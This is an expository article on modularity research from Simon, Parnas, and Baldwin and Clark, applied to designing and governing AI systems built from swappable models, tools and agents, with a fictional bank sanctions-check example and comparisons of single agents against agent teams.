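# Modularity research and the governance of AI systems built from interchangeable parts

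## What modularity means and how it came to be studied

Modularity is the degree to which a complex system divides into parts that are tightly connected internally but only weakly connected to each other. A desktop computer is quite modular because its owner can replace the graphics card without touching the memory or the keyboard. Researchers study where to divide a system, what each part should do, how to describe the connections between parts, and how to keep the system working while its owners replace some of them. Economists, product engineers, programmers, organisation theorists and biologists have contributed, most of them since the 1960s.

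Many organisations now run AI systems that connect a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) to search engines, databases, other software and human reviewers. The parts often come from different suppliers, who change them when they like. A bank or regulator that has to answer for such a system needs to know how a change to one part affects the rest. Designers of computers, cars and companies have faced this problem for decades, but only some of what they learned carries over well to AI.

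### The basic terms

Chen and Crilly, in *Modularity and Complexity*, tried to write definitions that both a biologist and a programmer could accept. They define a system as a set of entities and the connections or interactions between them, where any entity may itself be a system. A hospital, for example, is a system of wards, each of which is a system of people, beds and machines.

A module is a part of a system whose elements depend strongly on one another and weakly on the rest of the system. An interface is the agreed description of how two modules connect and what passes between them. Chen and Crilly count standards, protocols and languages as interfaces, as well as physical connectors such as plugs and sockets. A dependency is a relation in which changing one part may force a change in another. For example, if a phone maker moves to a new charging socket, the charger has to change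 too, but a change to the phone's colour doesn't affect the charger.

Chen and Crilly call a group of elements a module only if its elements depend strongly on one another and weakly on elements outside it, and if the group matches exactly one function. Many real parts fail that test. The steel body of a modern car, for example, keeps out the rain and also carries the loads that a separate frame once carried. A looser definition, based only on dependencies, does not limit how many functions a module has.

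### Near-decomposability

The word "weakly" in these definitions comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), a lecture to the American Philosophical Society by Herbert Simon, then a professor of administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Simon described a complex system, roughly, as a large number of parts that interact in a way that makes the behaviour of the whole hard to work out, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. He observed that such systems very often take the form of hierarchies, meaning only that they consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on, without anyone having to be in charge. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and a chart of who talks to whom in a society would show families inside villages.

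Simon then compared the interactions within subsystems with those between them. In a very thin gas, the forces between molecules are so small that a physicist can treat each molecule as if the others were absent. He called such a system decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules begin to matter, though they remain far smaller than the forces inside each molecule. The system is then nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, but in the long run it depends on some aggregate of them, such as an average, and only on that aggregate.

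His illustration was a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate fairly well, and whose partitions between the cubicles in a room insulate poorly. A small example with made-up numbers shows how different "weak" and "negligible" can be. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each, and each cubicle in A backs onto one in B. Inside a room, each degree of difference between the two cubicles cools the warmer one and warms the cooler one by one degree per hour. Between two cubicles that back onto each other, each degree of difference cools the warmer one and warms the cooler one by *k* degrees per hour, where *k* is small. At the start, the cubicles in A are at 30 and 22 degrees, an average of 26, and those in B are at 16 and 12, an average of 14.

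The temperature gap inside each room shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−2*t*), with *t* in hours, whatever the wall is like. After three hours it is about two hundredths of a degree. The gap between the rooms' average temperatures is 12 · e^(−2*kt*), so how fast it shrinks depends on *k*. The average temperatures of A and B are as follows.

| Time | Negligible link (*k* = 0.000001) | Weak link (*k* = 0.01) | Strong link (*k* = 1) |
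| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 26.00 and 14.00 | 26.00 and 14.00 | 26.00 and 14.00 |
| 3 hours | 26.00 and 14.00 | 25.65 and 14.35 | 20.01 and 19.99 |
| 100 hours | 26.00 and 14.00 | 20.81 and 19.19 | 20.00 and 20.00 |
| 240 hours | 26.00 and 14.00 | 20.05 and 19.95 | 20.00 and 20.00 |

An engineer who ignored the weak link would be wrong by about a third of a degree after three hours and about six degrees after ten days, so a short test would hardly reveal the link. With the strong link, the rooms never have settled temperatures of their own, and it makes little sense to treat them as two rooms. Designers call a product like that integral, because its parts have to be designed together. The point about averages also holds here. If the cubicles in A had started at 40 and 12 degrees, which again average 26, the average temperature of room B would have followed exactly the same path. After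 the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to measure its temperature.

Simon acknowledged that very few of all possible systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought the property was common in nature and society, with exceptions such as consumption in an economy. Most industries deal heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so the consumption part of the economy has strong links almost everywhere.

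### What the main definitions measure

Simon measures how strongly the parts affect one another while the system runs. His evidence is a table of rates, such as the heat flows above, or a count of conversations in an office.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, of Harvard Business School, define modularity in terms of design decisions. According to Frandsen (2017), in *Evolution of Modularity Literature*, their book *Design Rules* (2000) defines a module in almost the same words: its elements are interdependent among themselves and highly independent of those in other modules. But the dependencies they mean are between design decisions. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* separates hidden modules, where a decision affects nobody else's decisions, from visible ones, which hold the design rules that everybody must obey. To measure modularity in this way, an investigator asks each designer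 whose work would have to change if theirs did. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, say that engineers modularise to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to leave room for a future they cannot predict, all of which benefit designers.

In 2000, the management scholar Melissa Schilling proposed treating modularity as a continuum, defined by the degree to which people can separate and recombine a system's components. Looser coupling between components makes a system more modular, as do rules of assembly that allow mixing and matching. By this definition nearly every system is modular to some extent, and researchers can ask whether it is becoming more or less so. Personal computers, for example, began as all-in-one boxes and quickly became more modular.

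The definitions usually agree, but they can conflict. A graphics card and a processor exchange data at a very high rate, so they are tightly connected when the system runs. Their designers hardly need to communicate, though, since both follow a published standard for the slot, and buyers mix cards and processors from different makers. A human liver is nearly the reverse. It has dense chemistry inside and interacts with the rest of the body mainly through the blood, so it scores well on Simon's measure. It has no designers, so a definition based on how designers communicate can't be applied to it. Surgeons can transplant it only into a carefully matched body, and the recipient usually needs drugs for life to tolerate it.

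In *What exactly is Product Modularity?*, Fixson (2006) compared 85 works from engineering and management and concluded that "modularity" names a bundle of product characteristics. Some authors mean that each part contains one technical function, some that the user can rearrange the parts, and others that the product is simpler to assemble. Of the 85 works, 24 took the module boundaries as given and considered only the effects of replacing one part with another. Fixson thinks the overlapping definitions probably explain why so few studies had tested the supposed benefits against data. A claim that modularity speeds up innovation is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the researchers counted as modularity.

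### How the field grew

The word "module" is much older than research on modularity. Russell (2012), in *Modularity*, traced it through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that for centuries it mostly meant a unit of size or proportion, like those builders used for classical columns. In the 1930s Albert Farwell Bemis, an American bag manufacturer who was passionate about housing reform, based an industrial programme on the module. He wanted every maker of doors, windows and beams to work in multiples of a four-inch cube, so that parts from different factories would fit the same house. Engineers took up modular construction for electronic computers in the 1950s and 1960s. By then "module" was coming to mean a self-contained part of a larger system, and after the mid-1970s it spread in that sense to biology, education, military planning and knitting.

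Frandsen lists the works on which the management literature rests, including Simon (1962), Christopher Alexander on design (1964), Martin Starr on modular production (1965), James Thompson on how organisations group interdependent work (1967), and David Parnas on software (1972). Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed that each module should hide a design decision from the others. Interest in modularity stayed modest until the 1990s, when Karl Ulrich classified products by how their functions map onto their physical parts, and Baldwin and Clark began the study of the computer industry that became *Design Rules*. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation*, credit the debate over modular versus integrated design with reviving interest in Simon's early ideas.

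Frandsen systematically studied how the field developed after 1990. He searched a large database of academic journals, found 888 records on modularity in management and related fields up to 2015, discarded those that mentioned it only in passing, and analysed the reference lists of the remaining 636. The articles from the 1990s contained about 1,400 references in total, and those from 2010 to 2015 about 18,000. Articles with similar reference lists fell into nine groups, among them mass customisation, the boundaries of firms, new product development and modular care for elderly people. Over time, research spread from products to organisations, supply chains and services, and shifted from theoretical papers towards more empirical ones.

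The map is rough. The nine groups are based on the 68 articles with the most references in common, and they account for about 38 per cent of the variation in what those articles cite. The search included only work that the database classifies under management, business, economics or operations research, so it left out most of software engineering and nearly all of biology. The map does show fairly reliably how management scholars came to the topic and whom they read.

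*Design Rules* has remained a central text. Twenty years after its publication, a special issue of the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change*, *The Power of Modularity Today*, reviewed its influence on the study of organisations, strategy, industry structure and innovation. *Design Rules, Volume 2* (Baldwin, 2024) examines how different technologies influence the strategy and structure of the organisations that use them. Russell is more critical of the first volume. He finds its account of IBM's System/360 computers insightful but incomplete as history, because it understates the extent to which earlier computer engineers already talked in modular terms. Russell also notes that people who analyse modularity in information systems are usually advocates of it, which is a reason for caution when the benefits look large.

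Biologists also ask whether modular organisms adapt faster. Simon used a parable about two watchmakers to argue that complex forms arise far sooner when nature can build them from stable intermediate forms. His example of a safe is closer to adaptation. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a thief who must find the whole combination at once will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and will need only about five hundred. An organism resembles the clicking safe to the extent that a mutation can change one group of traits without affecting the others. Selection can then improve the jaw without harming the leg. Simon warned against taking the numbers in his watchmaker parable seriously, and he suspected that the safe example exaggerates the saving because it assumes every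 arrangement is equally likely. The advantage is presumably also smaller when survival requires the jaw and the leg to change together.

### What a component-built AI system contains

An AI system built from components combines one or more models with separate parts that people can, at least in principle, change one at a time. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the parts into models, algorithms and tools.

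The model does the reading and writing. With each request, the operator sends it instructions, often several pages long, that set out the task, the limits and the form of the answer. Document search finds relevant passages in a collection and adds them to the request, so the model can use facts that were not in its training data. Tools are ordinary programs that the system can call, such as a calculator, a database or a payment service. An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next one. The orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or itself an agent, divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. A handoff is the message that passes work from one component to the next. Many systems also have separate checks, such as a verifier that tests an answer before anyone uses it or a filter that blocks forbidden requests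 and replies.

Gravara and colleagues distinguish the layout of a composed system, which fixes the roles and the order of work, from its configuration, which determines the model and settings used for each role. Every model can therefore be replaced without changing the layout. But two systems with the same layout can perform quite differently, and a change to one model or setting can affect accuracy, speed and cost at once. In their case studies on object detection, question answering and mathematics, composed systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a single large model while cutting response time by up to 60 per cent and cost by up to 71 per cent.

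Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, is more optimistic about containing such effects. The chapter describes an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a planner proposes a cause and some tests, a router chooses the tools, and a gateway checks every command against a fixed format before anything runs. A verifier compares the proposal with the rules, and a supervisor can stop the whole process and call a human. Nowaczyk argues that dividing responsibilities this way lets an engineer strengthen the verifier without disturbing the planner. This argument rests on the design of an imagined system, whereas the performance shifts in the other paper were measured. The two are compatible if the links between well-separated components are weak, and Nowaczyk's optimism goes too far only if those links are treated as negligible.

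### An invented example: the bank's customer check

A fictional mid-sized bank must check every company that wants to open an account. Its system has five components: a language model bought from an AI company, a document search, a sanctions-screening tool from another supplier, a deciding component that the bank's programmers wrote, and a human reviewer. The deciding component also acts as the orchestrator.

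When a shipping company applies, the deciding component queries the document search for its registration papers, ownership filings and any earlier correspondence. The language model reads these and writes a short summary that lists the owners and directors. The screening tool compares each name with official sanctions lists and scores every possible match. The deciding component applies the bank's rules to the scores and the summary, flags any score above a set threshold, and recommends accepting or refusing the customer. The reviewer reads the file and signs the decision.

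| Part | Possible exchange | What the exchange may disturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | A newer version, or another company's model | The fit of the instructions; the spelling of the names that go to the screening tool |
| The model's instructions | A new text | The form and content of everything the model writes |
| Document search | Another search product, or a larger collection | Which papers the model receives |
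| Sanctions-screening tool | Another supplier's tool | The meaning of the scores behind the bank's threshold |
| Deciding component | New rules, or an agent in place of fixed rules | Every other part, since all the work passes through it |
| Human reviewer | Another member of staff | Strictness on borderline cases |

The screening tool is a very good module by Schilling's measure, because several firms sell one and the bank could change supplier in a few weeks. The deciding component has strong links to everything else, much like the consumers in Simon's economy.

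Changing the language model can affect the screening tool's results, even though only a handful of names per application pass between them. Suppose the bank moves to a newer model. The old one wrote a Russian surname as "Yevdokimov" and the new one writes it as "Evdokimov". Both spellings are correct. The tool gives the new spelling a slightly lower score against the entry on the sanctions list, the score falls just below the bank's threshold, and the file reaches the reviewer without a warning. A trial on fifty applications might well show no difference between the two models. Over a year of applications, the difference would appear in the screening results, even though nobody had changed the screening tool.

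## Deciding whether to split a system, and how finely

The bank's customer check has five components. The bank could instead have given one agent the documents, the sanctions lists and the rules, or split the language model's job among three agents, with one looking for owners, another looking for directors and a third checking them both. A finer division lets people improve or replace smaller parts, but it also adds connections through which a change in one part can disrupt another.

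### The watchmakers

Simon uses a parable of two watchmakers to quantify the benefit of splitting a system. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

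Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption each time either man adds a part, then multiplied three ratios to compare how long they take per watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies per watch and Tempus only one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his subassemblies, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 shows that Tempus takes about 3,600 times as long per watch, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

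The exact answer is about half that. Simon's shortcut charges Hora five parts for every attempt, which is right for the interrupted ones, but nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten parts. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of parts a watchmaker adds in order to complete an assembly of *n* parts, and let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each part. He first has to get *n* − 1 parts together and then add one more, and with probability *p* the phone rings during that last addition and he is back at the beginning. So

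*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *p* · *E*(*n*), which gives *E*(*n*) = ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*.

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch. Hora adds about 10.6 parts per subassembly, or 1,174 for all 111 subassemblies, so he is about 2,000 times faster. The same formula covers other ways of dividing the watch and other interruption rates.

| Way of building the watch | Assemblies per watch | Parts added, *p* = 0.01 | Parts added, *p* = 0.001 | Parts added, no interruptions |
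| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In one piece (Tempus) | 1 | 2,316,000 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| Ten blocks of 100 parts, then joined | 11 | 1,743 | 1,062 | 1,010 |
| Tens at every level (Hora) | 111 | 1,174 | 1,116 | 1,110 |
| Pairs and fives in turn | 666 | 1,699 | 1,668 | 1,665 |

Almost all of the gain comes from first dividing the watch into ten blocks. At the higher rate of interruption, Hora's subassemblies of ten parts are faster still, but subassemblies of two or five parts are slower than Hora's because each join takes work. When interruptions are a tenth as frequent, ten large blocks are faster than Hora's tens. With no interruptions, Tempus, who doesn't divide the watch, is fastest.

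Simon did not take the figure seriously. He thought his assumptions understated the advantage of subassemblies, because large assemblies are probably harder to hold together than the formula implies. But the assumption that Hora's subassemblies always fit together without adjustment overstates the advantage, because it means he never has to reopen one after working on another. The parable is also about building a known design many times, whereas most people who split a product or an AI system want to improve it.

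### The option value of modules

Baldwin and Clark asked what splitting a system is worth to designers who try out improvements without knowing which will work. They borrowed the idea of an option from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade. For designers, the option is the right to adopt a new design or keep the old one.

Suppose a firm redesigns a whole product, and the change in value follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Half the time the new version is worse, so the firm discards it and gains nothing. The average gain across all outcomes is σ / √(2π), or about 0.4σ.

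If the product consists of *m* equal modules whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole, each module has a variance of σ²/*m*, because variances of independent quantities add, and so a standard deviation of σ/√*m*. One redesign of each module gains 0.4σ/√*m* on average, and *m* such gains come to 0.4σ√*m*. The split product therefore gains √*m* times as much as the undivided product from the same round of redesign, because the firm can keep only the good changes instead of having to accept the bad ones with them.

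Costs reduce this gain. Baldwin and Clark's formula for the net option value of module *i* is

NOV*ᵢ* = the maximum over *k* of [ σ*ᵢ* √*nᵢ* · *Q*(*k*) − *Cᵢ* · *k* − *Zᵢ* ].

Here *k* is the number of attempts at the module, *nᵢ* is the module's size and σ*ᵢ* measures how much attempts at it vary in value. *Q*(*k*) is the average gain from the best of *k* attempts, in standard deviations, counted as zero if none beats the existing module. *Q*(*k*) is 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two and 0.89 for three. *Cᵢ* is the cost of designing and testing one attempt, and *Zᵢ* is the cost of changing the other modules that depend on this one. If the result is negative, the firm leaves the module alone.

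Suppose a product with σ = 100, in thousands of dollars, is split into *m* = 4 equal modules, so that σ√*n* is 50 for each. Before costs, one attempt at the whole gains 40, and one attempt at each module gains 4 × 20 = 80 in total, which is √4 times as much. Each attempt at a module costs 12, and each attempt at the undivided product costs 30. Three modules are hidden. The fourth is visible, and replacing it means reworking the others at a cost of 25.

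| Attempts | Net value, hidden module | Net value, visible module | Net value, undivided product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | −17 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | −15 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | −17 | −1 |

The firm should make two attempts at each hidden module and leave the visible one alone, for a total value of 30. The undivided product is worth 10, so splitting is worthwhile if agreeing on the design rules costs less than 20. If replacing any of the four modules forced rework costing more than 10, the split would be worth nothing, and the firm would do better with the undivided product.

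For an AI system, *Cᵢ* is often small, since trying another model can mean changing a line of code and running some tests. *Zᵢ* is harder to know. The way the bank's language model spells names affects the screening tool, so the model is not really a hidden module, even though nobody else has to approve its replacement.

Easy replacement also has a disadvantage for the seller of a system. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, simulated firms that first improved their own designs and then copied the leaders. Fully modular designs and nearly modular ones, which keep a few links between modules, improved about equally well. But imitators soon caught up with leaders with fully modular designs, while leaders with nearly modular designs kept their advantage. The researchers suggest that IBM may have had this problem after it made its computers modular, because other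 firms could then sell devices that plugged into them. The same process benefits buyers of AI components by giving them more suppliers to choose from.

### What happens when the division is wrong

Baldwin and Clark's calculation assumes that the designers have put the boundaries in the right places. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated designers who had put them in the wrong places. In their model, a firm is 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five true modules of six decisions each, with a few weak links between modules. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1 to the firm's performance, and the computer draws a new number whenever that decision, or any decision it depends on, takes a new setting. The firm's performance is the average of the 30 contributions, so a firm with random settings scores about 0.5.

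The designers do not know the true modules. They divide the list into 1, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 or 30 equal parts and give each part to a team. In every period, each team picks one of its decisions at random and checks whether reversing it would improve the average of its own part. If so, the team reverses it, regardless of the effect on the other parts. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each division 100 times and averaged the results.

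After 100 periods, firms with the correct five modules had levelled off at 0.680. Firms with one module had reached 0.663 and were still improving, and by period 1,000 they had reached 0.6847. Firms with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and had hardly improved since period 10. Firms with three or six modules did not differ significantly from those with five, so a small error in the number of modules made little difference. Firms with 10, 15 or 30 modules all did significantly worse.

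An undivided firm is slow because it tries only one change per period, but it judges each change by its effect on the whole firm, so it never adopts one that makes the firm worse off. A firm with 30 modules can make up to 30 changes at once, each without regard to the other 29. The bank could have the same problem with two employees. One writes the language model's instructions and must keep missed matches low, so she tells the model to list every possible spelling of a name. The other sets the screening threshold and must keep false alarms low, so he raises it. The tool then misses more matches, so she asks for still more spellings. Each change improves one person's figures, and the system never settles. One person in charge of both would soon find a tolerable combination.

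### Swapping parts without tuning them

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten firms copy modules from one another. A firm adopts another firm's version of a module if that version scored higher in the firm it came from than the adopter's own version did in the adopter. Buyers do roughly the same when they choose a component by its benchmark score.

When firms only swapped modules and never adjusted them, five modules still did best, but firms with too many modules now did better than firms with too few. With only one module, a swap copies another firm's entire design, so no firm can do better than the best of the ten starting designs. More generally, swapping in a larger module replaces more decisions at once and is more likely to bring in some bad ones. Over-split designs also stop cycling, because swapping ends once all ten firms have the same versions. Every design had nearly reached its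 maximum by period 15.

When firms did both, the earlier ordering returned. Five modules reached 0.718, most of the other designs levelled off between 0.69 and 0.71, and designs with 15 or 30 modules barely improved on their starting values. Ethiraj and Levinthal estimated that each excess module lowered performance by 0.0075 and each missing module lowered it by 0.0059. The difference per module is small, but a designer can have up to 25 modules too many and at most four too few.

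They thought firms that only swap components were hard to find. An organisation that buys AI components comes fairly close, because it usually cannot alter the inside of a model or a screening tool. If it only swaps products, the simulation suggests it should prefer several smaller components to one large bundle when it is unsure where the boundaries lie. It also needs a market with a variety of products, because swapping can only spread good versions that already exist.

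Most operators do more than that. They tune the system by rewriting instructions, moving thresholds and editing the deciding component's rules. Suppliers also tune when they update a model, and they judge the update by their own tests rather than the operator's results. The warning about over-splitting applies to these operators, and they should lean towards fewer, larger parts.

*The power and limits of modularity* (Fang and Kim, 2018) replicated Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, in which teams change one decision at a time and judge each change by the module's own performance. It compared this with a rival model called S-search, in which a team changes several decisions within a module at once and the organisation judges the result by its overall performance. S-search did better, and Fang and Kim attribute a significant part of its advantage to the simultaneous changes. They also found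 that judging by overall performance works only when combined with simultaneous changes. A plausible reason is that once the design is fairly good, the organisation rejects nearly every change to a single decision and gets stuck, while a group of changes can reach a better design that no single step would.

S-search kept a smaller advantage even when the problem was not modular. Fang and Kim therefore advise managers who do not know whether their modules fit the task to experiment with several decisions in one module at a time and have someone responsible for the whole organisation evaluate the result. Part of the damage from over-splitting in the earlier simulation comes from how the teams judge their changes, so an organisation stuck with poor boundaries can still limit that damage. For the bank, this would mean changing the model and its instructions together and judging them by how well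 the whole check catches sanctioned customers.

### One AI agent or several

Simulated firms are far simpler than language models. Since 2025 several groups have directly compared a single agent with a team on the same task. A fair test limits both to similar amounts of computing, because a team that uses ten times as much may do better for that reason alone. Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

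Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the instructions, tools and average number of reasoning tokens the same. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers together. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two. The table gives the single agent's average score on each set of tasks, and the relative change with the best and the worst kind of team.

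| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
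| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The financial questions divide into parts that agents can work on separately. One agent can read the news about regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered none of it in depth. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent must look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object, in that order. The teams assigned one agent to find the recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the messages between agents used up tokens that it needed for planning.

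On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously. Centralised teams took about 28 turns per task and hybrid teams 44, compared with seven for a single agent. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to help when a single agent solves less than about 45 per cent of the tasks, and to hurt when it solves more. The rule predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. However, it rests on only six sets of tasks, and the term that produces it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same set.

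Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan before running the tests. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

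The team did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. In the 12 pairings used for the main estimate, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two pairings where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, it tied in one of those two, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost in the other. The policy adviser was meant partly to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but these fell only from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations. The team ran out of tokens in 666 conversations.

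Part of this loss was probably due to a badly designed connection. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as given. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised that share to 72 per cent in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change. As a control, they had one agent follow the same routine of planning and reviewing without dividing the work. In one of the two pairings where the rule predicted a gain, this agent scored 36 per cent, the ordinary single agent 34 and the team 12. The extra planning therefore did no harm there, and the team's lower score came from dividing the work or from the missing descriptions. The customers were also simulated, and with a different simulator the tied pairing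 became a 10-point gain for the team.

Customer service is hard to divide because the customer supplies information a little at a time, so nobody can assign the subtasks at the start. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, built a task that is easier to divide. Each problem gives a table of share prices and the trades of several investors, and asks which investor could first (or last) have reached a certain profit. The calculations for each investor are independent of the others. GPT-5 solved 57.0 per cent of these problems when it took the majority answer from five attempts. With a division designed by experts, it solved 96.5 per cent at a similar cost. In that design, one agent turned the question into a fixed format, and for each investor a second agent found the prices and a third did the calculations. Ordinary program code assigned the work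 and compared the results.

This success does not fit the 45 per cent rule well, because GPT-5 was already above the threshold. GPT-4o, which scored only 22.1 per cent alone, gained nothing from the same design because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors. The structure of the task therefore seems a better guide than the single agent's score, provided the model can do each piece reliably.

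Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested six systems that design their own teams automatically. These mostly did worse than the five-answer majority vote, at up to ten times the cost, although some did better on very hard mathematics. Many of the teams had no real division of labour. In one system, GPT-5 agents with different roles agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases. Another system produced 14 designs, half of which only asked the same question three times and combined the answers.

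Results from other settings are also mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. In *LLM-IDEA* (2026), however, five agents that deliberated together worked out hidden physical laws better than one agent with the same number of model calls, about 40. The group got an average of 2.4 successive layers of the law right, and the single agent got one. That comparison used only eight runs of each, on one kind of problem. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the tokens used per agent in building applications fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total use kept growing throughout, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a smaller one.

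### Signs of splitting too much or too little

Intel divided the work on its Itanium processor in a way that looked sensible but went wrong. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote Hamilton's 2001 account, in which as many as 500 engineers worked in separate groups, each designing one part of the chip without knowing exactly how the parts would fit together. In mid-1996 the project's leaders put the modules together on a plan for the first time and found that the chip was too large to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their parts, but these kept growing as the engineers refined them. Intel eventually switched to a new manufacturing process that made every wire and transistor smaller, which delayed the project by a few months.

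Then the engineers began adjusting the timing of signals, since the slowest signals limit the speed of the whole chip. Changes that sped up one module disrupted signals in others, and a single change could create new work for several hundred people.

The modules shared the chip's area and the timing of its signals, which none of the groups controlled. Ethiraj and Levinthal interpret the case as one of too much modularity. This is plausible, but nobody built the chip another way for comparison, and 500 people could hardly have designed it as a single piece. Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard also had just one design, so they could not replace a poor module with a better one from a rival team. Teams of AI agents share limited resources too. Yang and Shi's agents drew on one supply of tokens and often used it up before they had finished with the customer.

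Engineers can recognise an over-split system by what happens when they change it. Each part improves on its own tests while the whole system's performance stays flat or fluctuates. Fixing one part regularly creates work in others, and testing and integration take up more and more of the schedule. In an AI system, further signs are agents that repeat one another's work, instructions that the receiving agent cannot carry out, and company rules that reach one agent but not the next. An easy check is to merge two neighbouring parts and see whether the results hold up at lower cost.

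Under-splitting is easier to miss because nothing visibly breaks. The system improves steadily but slowly, since people can work on only one or two things at a time. Replacing one poor function means replacing several good ones with it. A single agent may also need splitting if it works through long, unrelated documents one after another and runs out of context before the last, as in the financial tasks.

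The bank can apply both sets of signs to its own check. If it has to reset the screening threshold whenever someone edits the language model's instructions, one person should be in charge of both, even though the screening tool and the model come from different suppliers. If the model reads hundreds of pages of ownership filings for a single applicant and misses directors near the end, the bank could give each subsidiary's filings to a separate agent and combine the lists with ordinary code.

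## Finding where to draw the boundaries between modules

Those signs appear only once a system is running, so anyone who has to divide a system before building it needs another way to place the boundaries. The best-known method comes from a 1972 paper about a small program for indexing titles.

### Parnas's index program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing the same program. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For example, the invented titles *Birds of Norway* and *Norway in Winter* would produce six entries: "Birds of Norway", "in Winter Norway", "Norway Birds of", "Norway in Winter", "of Norway Birds" and "Winter Norway in". A reader who looks up Norway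 finds both books together. Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, so he treated it as a stand-in for a large project with several teams.

Most programmers would divide the program by processing step. An input module reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each memory word. A shift module makes a table of where each shift starts, an alphabetizing module sorts that table, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the other four in order. The modules share the tables in memory, so each module's programmers have to know exactly how the tables are laid out.

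Parnas's alternative has six modules. The extra one, line storage, holds the lines, and other modules can access them only by calling its functions, for instance to fetch the third character of the second word of line 7. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, so the rest of the program can treat them as stored lines even if the shifter computes them on demand. The alphabetizer has a function that returns the shift at a given position in alphabetical order. Input, output and master control work much as before.

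Parnas then listed five design decisions that people were likely to change later, and counted the modules that each change would affect.

| Change | Division by processing step | Division by hidden decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in main memory | All five modules | Line storage |
| Pack the characters differently | All five modules | Line storage |
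| Store the shifts in full, not just their starting points | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
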